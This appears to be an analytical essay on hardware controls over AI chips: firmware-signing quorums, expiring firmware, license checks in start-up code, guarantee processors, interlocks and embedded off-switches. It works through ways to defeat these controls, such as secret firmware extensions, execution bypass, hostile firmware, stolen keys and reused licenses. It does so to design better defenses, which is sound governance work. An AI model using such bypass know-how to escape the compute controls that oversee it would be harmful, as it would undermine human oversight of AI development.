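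The number of signers needed to approve an update and the number needed to block it always add up to one more than the total number of signers. With five signers, a rule that takes four to approve takes only two to block. Making both harder requires more signers. Under a 5-of-9 quorum, approving and blocking each take five.

If every release needs the chip maker's signature, the maker can block any release by itself, and so can a government that orders it to stop signing.

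### Firmware with an expiry date

A blocked update does more damage if the old firmware is about to stop working. In Aarne and Petrie's design for international agreements, a few major states or blocs, the "approvers", must all approve new firmware. Each release expires after a set time, such as three months, measured by the chip's own clock, and the chip then locks until its owner installs a newer release. The earliest releases might last only one month so that developers could correct mistakes quickly.

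Expiry prevents owners from ignoring repairs forever. It also limits a state's ability to trick the others by waiting until they have installed a new restriction and then continuing to use the old firmware.

But if approval must be unanimous, expiry would let any one approver shut down every chip by refusing to sign the next release. Aarne and Petrie consider this particularly dangerous if an approver has found a way around the controls on its own chips, because it could then stop its rivals' chips while its own kept running.

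They therefore propose letting a smaller group extend the life of the current firmware. The extension might need signatures from a majority of approvers or, in the simplest version, from just one. An extension changes no code, so a single signer could not use it to delete the license check. It also keeps chips running if a compulsory signer disappears, as long as the extension does not need that signer too.

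### The secret extension

Aarne and Petrie point out that approvers could abuse extensions to keep old firmware for themselves. Suppose there are three blocs, A, B and C, and any one of them can sign an extension:

1. All three approve version 10, which expires on 31 March.
2. In February, researchers find that owners can bypass the license check in version 10. All three blocs approve version 11, which repairs it.
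3. Bloc A installs version 11 in its known data centers, as B and C do in theirs.
4. Bloc A also signs an extension of version 10 until 30 June, and sends it only to a hidden data center.
5. The chips there accept the extension, because one valid signature is enough and they cannot tell that version 11 exists.
6. In June, bloc A signs another extension.

Rollback protection does not prevent this. The hidden chips never installed version 11, so their counters still permit version 10.

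One remedy is to require more signatures for an extension. If two of the three blocs had to sign, A could not cheat alone, but any two could cheat together, or refuse to extend the firmware and demand concessions from the third. More approvers would help. With seven approvers and a four-signature rule, it would take four to extend firmware secretly or to lock everyone's chips. Aarne and Petrie mention that some people might welcome the power to refuse, since a group could use it to insist on more safety or a fairer division of AI's benefits.

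Remote attestation is another remedy, because it would reveal which chips still ran version 10. Bloc A could reply that the missing chips had been lost in transit. The other blocs could then insist that nobody issue licenses to those chips. Refusing licenses would work if version 11 had only added a new restriction, but it would fail here because the flaw in version 10 lets the chips run without them.

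In Aarne and Petrie's third remedy, the guarantee processors would hold the approvers' keys and number everything they sign. A processor could then refuse to sign an extension that conflicted with a newer release. This would prevent the abuse only if no copy of the key existed elsewhere, and Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research.

A transparency log could also help. If chips accepted only extensions that independent witnesses had seen in a public log, bloc A could still extend version 10, but B and C would find out without having to trust A's chips or key storage. A log combined with a majority rule for extensions is probably the most practical defense, although B and C would still have to decide how to respond to an extension they discovered.

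### Faster routes for urgent repairs

Petrie and Aarne suggest different signature thresholds for different kinds of update, but a lower threshold for urgent repairs would weaken protection against hostile firmware, because a chip cannot distinguish a repair from an attack. If two of five signatures are enough for any release marked "urgent", an attacker will mark a hostile release "urgent", so the firmware quorum is effectively 2 of 5.

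If an attacker has a 5% chance of capturing each signer, as assumed earlier, this exception raises the attacker's chance of success from 0.12% to 2.3%. If any one of the five could sign in an emergency, the chance would be 23%, more than four times the chance if the chip maker signed everything alone, because the attacker could choose the weakest of five targets.

An emergency route is safer if it allows only limited changes. Two signers might be allowed to switch off a faulty function or change a setting within a fixed range, but not install new code. This keeps the single-signer path closed as long as the two signers cannot alter the license check and ordinary firmware cannot change the limits on their power. They could still disrupt other people's chips, so their changes should lapse after a week or two unless the full quorum confirms them.

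*Waiting periods.* Designers could instead let urgent firmware skip a waiting period if more signers approve it. For example, a chip might accept firmware from three of five signers after 14 days, or from four of five immediately. Four signers would be available within a day about 92% of the time. An attacker would have only a 0.003% chance of capturing four, so the emergency route would be harder to capture than the ordinary one. But it would be vulnerable to deception, because if four signers overlooked a hidden bypass, they could put it on chips before anyone else had time to object.

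Even if each license names a minimum firmware version, an owner can put off installing a repair until its current license runs out, which could take three months in Petrie and Aarne's example. Shorter licenses would spread repairs faster, but the license signers would have to be available more often. For isolated data centers, Petrie and Aarne suggest data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, so that licenses could come in frequently without creating a way for secrets to leave.

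This arrangement adds no new way to sign firmware, so it does not reopen the single-signer path. An emergency rule that let one party issue licenses would, because that party could run the chips without changing the firmware.

### Fallback modes and rules that only loosen

When its firmware or license expired, a chip could switch to a restricted mode instead of stopping completely. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* compares the permissions in this mode to a bill of rights for chip owners. The chip might always work in small clusters with little outside bandwidth, or always run programs that authorities had signed as safe. A hospital could keep using an approved AI model while governments argued over the next update.

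It is hard to choose how much an unlicensed chip should be able to do in this fallback mode. At 1% of normal performance, as in the RAND scheme, 100,000 unlicensed chips would do about as much work as 1,000 licensed ones. Petrie and Aarne warn that a high limit would weaken control over the chips, while a very low one would hardly differ from having no fallback.

A fallback mode reduces the need for emergency signatures, since the chips keep some of their functions without them. But if one state can declare programs permanently safe, it could approve whatever it wanted to run without the other signers. A flaw in the fallback code might be even worse, because an attacker could exploit it without any signature. The signers also could not force anyone to repair it, since owners must be able to rely on the fallback whatever the signers do.

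Another option is a one-way rule, or "ratchet", under which restrictions can only become looser. The simplest version has no expiry dates and lets owners decline any update. Aarne and Petrie imagine using this approach after a major AI accident. New chips would start out blocking all large workloads, and later updates would add exceptions for those that proved safe. But nobody could force owners to repair flaws, and better algorithms might make even small workloads dangerous.

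If one signature were enough for an emergency update that loosens restrictions, but not for one that adds them, owners would have little to fear from new restrictions. The rule would not protect a license quorum, though, because removing the license check also loosens restrictions. A single signer could then remove the check, which the firmware quorum is meant to prevent. The opposite rule might be more useful, with the chip letting updates raise the number of signatures a license needs but never lower it. But if the signers raised the number by mistake, or some of them later lost their keys, nobody could lower it.

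### Switching off other people's chips

Measures that spread repairs quickly can also spread a harmful update. If an attacker gained control of three of five firmware signers, it could sign a release that disabled every chip in one country. Owners there could refuse to install it if updates were voluntary. But if their current firmware was about to expire, or their next license required the new version, they would lose the use of their chips whether or not they installed it.

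A group that controls licenses can lock out chips without a firmware update by refusing to renew their licenses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes licensing as a "pause button" for AI development. Authorities could refuse renewal for chips that had entered a prohibited country, had links to a banned organization or had come under new export controls. Such decisions are partly political, and a bloc with n − m + 1 votes in the license quorum could block renewals for a rival's chips.

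Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, treats the destruction of license keys as a separate threat, because chips would stop working permanently if nobody could sign new licenses. He recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places, although each backup gives thieves another target. In case communications fail, he suggests making licenses last for days and delivering them by satellite or on hand-carried storage devices.

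In that design, however, a chip's allowance returns to zero whenever it loses power, and each new license must match a new random number from the chip, so a data center could not keep spare licenses for an emergency. An attacker who briefly cut the data center's power could shut it down until the license signers could be reached.

Lockouts would be harder if chips accepted a license from any one of several major states, because a chip would then stop only if all of them refused. Aarne and Petrie suggest this as a protection against abuse, but it would also let any one of those states license as much computing power as it likes, which would defeat the purpose of a license quorum.

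The possibility of a lockout could also tempt a state to break an agreement. In Aarne and Petrie's simplified model, a state compares keeping the agreement, which has a value of 1, with starting an AI race. Suppose that winning the race is worth 1.5, that losing is worth nothing, and that the race has a 10% chance of ending in a catastrophe that is also worth nothing. If p is the state's chance of winning when there is no catastrophe, breaking the agreement pays only when

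1.5 × 0.9 × p > 1,

or when p is above about 74%. A state that could free its own chips and block its rivals' next firmware release might well believe that its chances were that good. Partly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie expect agreements to be more stable if chips only verify what states are doing and do not enforce rules, since every side could then respond to a violation at once.

Many governments would object to lockouts before any agreement reached that point. China already feared in 2025 that someone could turn off its H20 chips remotely. Firmware that stopped working every three months unless foreign governments signed a new release would formally give those governments that power. Ansari notes that researchers have proposed requiring several jurisdictions to agree before anyone disables a chip, but have not designed such a system in detail.

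NVIDIA's blog post against kill switches lists air-traffic radar and medical scanners among the uses of the company's GPUs, which suggests how much harm a lockout could do. Aarne and Petrie would avoid some of that harm by putting enforcement only on specialized AI chips.

American lawmakers have been considering a milder control, the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on the location of advanced AI chips. In November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills that might become part of the Senate's annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Its supporters distinguish it from remote shutdown. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* maintains that the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it cites only prevents the bill from being construed as requiring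 them, which could still leave a chip maker free to build one.

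## Putting the license check beyond the reach of firmware

A firmware quorum leaves the license check in firmware, where enough signers acting together can still remove it. Designers could instead put the check in a part of the chip that no firmware update can change. Signing firmware would then not help anyone escape the license quorum, and the coalitions able to run the chip would shrink from L ∪ F to L, those with enough license signers. In practice, the maker's firmware controls so much of a chip that it might still provide ways around the check.

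### License checks in start-up code

The smallest change would be to the code that runs before any firmware. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* describes a working example of such code, which an OpenTitan chip runs from read-only memory when it starts. The code checks the signature on the next program before running it. OpenTitan keeps this code as simple as possible because nobody can correct it later.

On an AI chip, such start-up code could refuse to run firmware unless a quorum of the license signers had signed it. The signers would still have to find any bypass hidden in a new release. Alternatively, the start-up code could check the license itself. The signers would then have less need to read the maker's firmware, because even a version with no license check could start only on a chip that had a valid license.

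However, start-up code finishes within moments, so an owner who never restarted the chip would need only one license. To prevent this, the start-up code could set a hardware timer that resets the chip when its allowance runs out, then lock the timer so that later code could not change it. OpenTitan's designs already lock some settings until the next reset. Regular resets would interrupt long computations, but operators of large clusters are used to interruptions. Petrie and Aarne mention a Meta training run on 16,000 H100s that had 466 interruptions in 54 days.

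Hostile firmware might also start the chip's computing cores without going through the protected code. NVIDIA reportedly puts 10 to 40 small processors on each GPU. If the protected code ran on one of them and another could start the cores, firmware on the second could bypass the license check.

The license signers' keys need as much protection as the code that checks licenses. Caliptra's fuses protect the maker's keys, but CHIPS Alliance lists the hash of the owner's keys among the chip's rewritable registers. If the license signers' keys were in a register like this, any code that could write to it at start-up could replace them.

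Chip makers have good reasons to avoid permanent code. OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* describes a compromise for larger chips that splits the start-up code into two parts. Nobody can change the base part, which the designers intend to verify fully. The second part contains steps specific to each chip, where mistakes are more likely. The maker can correct this second part by burning a signed patch into fuses, preferably at the factory but if necessary on chips already in use.

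A patch can replace code in at least 32 places, each as small as four bytes. Four bytes can hold a complete instruction, and changing one instruction might be enough to lower the number of signatures a license needs from five to one. Since the maker signs the patches, it could change a license check in the patchable part on its own. To prevent this, designers would have to put the check in the base part or make the chip require the license quorum's signatures on every patch.

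### A guarantee processor on the data path

A guarantee processor would run the license check on separate hardware, using code approved by its own group of signers. The chip maker could not change that code by signing new firmware for the AI chip. But the guarantee processor also needs a way to stop the AI chip, whatever firmware the chip is running.

Petrie and Aarne propose an "interlock", a component that all data and instructions must pass through to reach the AI chip. If the chip had no valid license, the guarantee processor could close this path. The interlock need not depend on how the AI chip works internally, since the chip can do little useful work without data.

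How well this works depends on where the interlock sits. The closer it is to the chip's computing cores, the harder it is to avoid, but the more data it has to handle. Petrie and Aarne estimate how much of an H100's computing power it would take to encrypt the traffic at each point:

| Interlock's position | Traffic per second | Encryption cost | What an unlicensed chip might still do |
|---|---|---|---|
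| Between the chip and its main memory | 3,000 GB | 11% | Very small tasks that fit in the chip's internal memory |
| On the direct links between GPUs | 900 GB | 3% | Work that fits on one GPU |
| On the connection to the wider network | 128 GB | 0.5% | Work that fits on one group of linked GPUs |

(The last column assumes that the interlock controls only that path and that data can still arrive by another.)

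Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for outsiders to add an interlock, because a company other than the GPU maker can supply it. Amazon already fits its own network cards to NVIDIA's NVL72 racks. But each rack links its 72 GPUs through separate switches, so data can travel between the GPUs without reaching the network card. A second network connects the racks to storage and the internet.

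An interlock on the network card could therefore stop a training run across thousands of racks but leave each rack working. Those working racks would matter a great deal if someone wanted to use AI to seize power, because millions of copies of a finished model can run on separate racks. Hostile firmware could also send data over any path the interlock did not control, so the designers would have to close every such path.

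In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) built a small working prototype of a gate on the only path to an accelerator. The test chip combined an ordinary processor with circuits that a designer can rewire. Normally, the processor starts a calculation by writing 12 values into the accelerator's control registers. Here, a separate circuit board approves each job by encrypting all 12 values together with a sequence number. The gate checks the whole job, records the sequence number so that it can't be reused, and only then writes the values itself.

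While the chip ran a language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered or repeated. The gate added about 10 microseconds per job, and the whole process took between 0.5% and 1.4% of the accelerator's running time. A computer-checked proof covers the gate's release logic for every possible input, but not the encryption circuit.

The experiment shows that fixed circuits can withhold work from an unmodified accelerator with little overhead, but the gate falls well short of a license check for a data center chip. One pass of the language model needed 210 separately approved jobs, too many for any group of governments to examine. The gate also uses a secret key that it shares with the approving board, so anyone who copied the key could approve jobs alone.

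Another weakness, more relevant to AI chips, is that resetting the gate erases its key and its record of used approvals. On the test chip, software on the processor can reset or replace the gate's circuits, so El-Hadedy assumes that a trusted part of the system controls both operations. If an AI chip's firmware could reset the guarantee processor and load new license keys, having separate signers would provide no protection.

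The guarantee processor's own manufacturer might build in a backdoor. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and acting on the decision of any two, although one compromised processor might then be able to sabotage the chip.

Ansari considers a single enclosed processor easier to protect physically than circuits spread across a chip, but warns that it creates a single point of failure. Nobody has published measurements of how much such a processor would slow a modern AI chip. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports that developers demonstrated an early prototype in November 2024. Petrie and Aarne describe an existing prototype that measures a chip's power use, which can help identify the kind of work the chip is doing but does not stop that work.

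### Thousands of small off-switches

The design that Petrie published in 2025 as an embedded off-switch builds the license check out of fixed circuits, with no firmware in the check at all. Thousands of small "security blocks" are spread across the AI chip. Each controls a simple function that the chip needs, such as part of an addition circuit or a switch that sends data left or right. Every block works independently:

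1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero, so the function it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a fresh 128-bit random number.
3. Firmware on the chip collects the numbers from all the blocks and sends them to the license signers, probably through the chip's owner.
4. The signers issue a license for each number, and the firmware delivers it to the right block.
5. The block checks that the license contains its number and that the signature matches a public key wired into the chip. If so, it raises its allowance.
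6. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops its function again.

The firmware that carries these messages doesn't have to be trustworthy, because it can't create a valid license. If it alters a license, the signature no longer matches, and if it delivers an old one, the block rejects it because the random number is different. Hostile firmware could still shut a chip down by not delivering a valid license.

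The risk that a random number will repeat is negligible. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each would use about 3.65 × 10^13 numbers in five years if every block received two licenses a day. The chance that a new number matched any of them would be about 1 in 10^25.

The blocks would take up little space. A compact circuit for checking elliptic-curve signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, and at four transistors per gate Petrie rounds this to 40,000 transistors for a whole block. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the share taken up by 10,000 blocks would be:

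10,000 × 40,000 ÷ (80 × 10^9) = 0.5%.

This figure excludes blocks with larger, quantum-resistant signature circuits. Fitting thousands of blocks into the chip's layout would also be harder than their total area suggests.

The off-switch is still a paper design. Petrie reports no prototype, and none is known to have appeared since.

If 100,000 chips each had 10,000 blocks, one round of licensing would require a billion licenses. To issue a round every day, each signer would have to produce about 11,600 signatures per second. The signers could decide which data centers to approve, but computers would have to do the signing, so the keys could not stay offline between decisions.

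Each chip would also send 160 kilobytes of random numbers per round. (Petrie's estimate of about 10 kilobytes would correspond to roughly 600 blocks.) Operators of isolated data centers might object, because someone could hide stolen data among the random numbers.

### Ways around the off-switch

Petrie calls routing work around the blocks "execution bypass". An attacker would rewrite a program to use only circuits that no block controlled. The maker's firmware could help by choosing which cores receive work. Chip makers already sell large chips with some faulty cores switched off, so working around dead circuits is routine. Petrie proposes auditing the physical layout to confirm that several blocks control every path for computation and data. Auditors would need access to designs that chip makers normally keep secret.

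Even on a chip without such gaps, firmware could make an allowance last longer. A block counts only the operations that pass through it, so firmware could arrange the same work to use fewer of them. Designers would also have to prevent firmware from accessing the circuits that factories use to test chips, since these can often set values inside the chip, perhaps including a block's allowance.

Licenses could also end up on the wrong chips. The blocks hold no secret with which to sign their random numbers, so there is no proof of which chip produced them. An owner with approval for one data center could submit numbers from a hidden one and use the licenses there. The signers would still limit the total amount of work, but they would not know where it took place.

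One of Petrie's alternative blocks could solve this. It combines a permanent block number with a counter stored in one-time fuses, so each license would work in only one block if the signers knew which block numbers belonged to which chip. Daily licenses for five years would need about 2,000 fuses per block. But burning a fuse requires a high voltage from outside the block. If firmware could turn off that voltage, the counter might not advance, and the owner might be able to reuse a license.

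### Flaws and keys that nobody can replace

A guarantee processor can be repaired if its signers approve, but a flaw in permanent start-up code or in an off-switch would last as long as the chip. The flaw might let the owner run the chip without a license, or it might stop the chip even though the owner has a valid license.

Petrie would put several kinds of blocks on each chip, so that a flaw in one kind would not unlock the whole chip. This does less to prevent accidental shutdowns. The chip needs all its essential functions, so it could stop if just one kind of block wrongly rejected valid licenses.

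Ordinary wear could have the same effect. If one block in a million failed each year, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would lose at least one. Designers could build the chip to tolerate a few dead blocks, but an attacker would then have fewer blocks to defeat.

Some of Petrie's alternative blocks rely on secrets that the factory stores in the chip and shares with the license signers. These blocks would help if quantum computers broke the elliptic-curve signatures. But anyone at the factory who copied the secrets could make licenses for those blocks without the quorum, so a chip should not depend on them alone.

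Petrie would wire the public license keys into the chip's design instead of burning them into fuses after manufacture, to prevent anyone from loading the wrong ones. The keys would then be as hard to replace as the circuits, so thieves who stole enough of the matching private keys could issue licenses for as long as the chips worked. Using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage, but each new key would require a change to the masks used to print the chip's circuits.

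OpenTitan's chips are more flexible because they have slots for spare public keys. If a signing key is stolen, however, the factory can revoke it only on chips it makes after learning of the theft. Earlier chips continue to accept firmware signed with that key.

As with firmware keys, the risk grows over time. If an attacker again has a 5% chance per year of stealing each key, its chance of holding enough keys to meet a 5-of-7 license quorum after five years is about 0.8%. If the signers replaced their keys every year, that chance would be 0.003%.

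A threshold signature would offer most of this benefit on a chip with a permanent public key, as long as the signers replaced their key shares every year and destroyed the old ones.

Designers can reduce the number of permanent mistakes by making as little of the license system as possible unchangeable. The signature check, the allowance and the circuit that stops the chip must be out of the firmware's reach, but the code that collects requests and delivers licenses can stay in firmware, where the maker can repair it.

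Fixed logic also means trusting the people who design and manufacture the chip instead of those who sign its firmware. Petrie therefore recommends auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for backdoors. Owners could still tamper with the hardware, but unlocking a chip with thousands of blocks would take thousands of precise alterations.

### Years until new chips take over

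Petrie and Aarne estimate that makers would need one to four years to add guarantee hardware to all the leading AI chips, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to make older ones obsolete at the frontier. The whole process would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. If the makers began at the start of 2027, it would end between late 2030 and late 2034.

Ansari cites a similar forecast of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread deployment. With the same starting date, widespread deployment would be reached in mid-2032 at the earliest.

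Adding a guarantee processor to existing machines might take two to four years if the work went smoothly, but an attacker could disconnect it more easily than a component inside the chip. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne wanted guarantee hardware to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centers that companies planned to build before 2030. A year later, Ansari still knew of no working prototype, so the 2027 date now looks unrealistic.

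The old chips will remain in use after the new ones go on sale, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that they will operate for years with limited guarantees or none. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that the total computing power of installed NVIDIA chips grows 2.3-fold each year. If that growth continued and every new chip had a built-in license check, chips without one would provide 43% of the total after one year, 19% after two and 8% after three.

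The old chips' share would shrink, but they would keep all their computing power. A group that already owned 100,000 of them could still run many copies of an AI model, and more efficient software might let it run more each year. Buyers who expected the new restrictions could also stock up on the last generation of chips without them. Regulators could require firmware licenses on those older chips in the meantime, but anyone with firmware-signing authority over them could still remove the license check.
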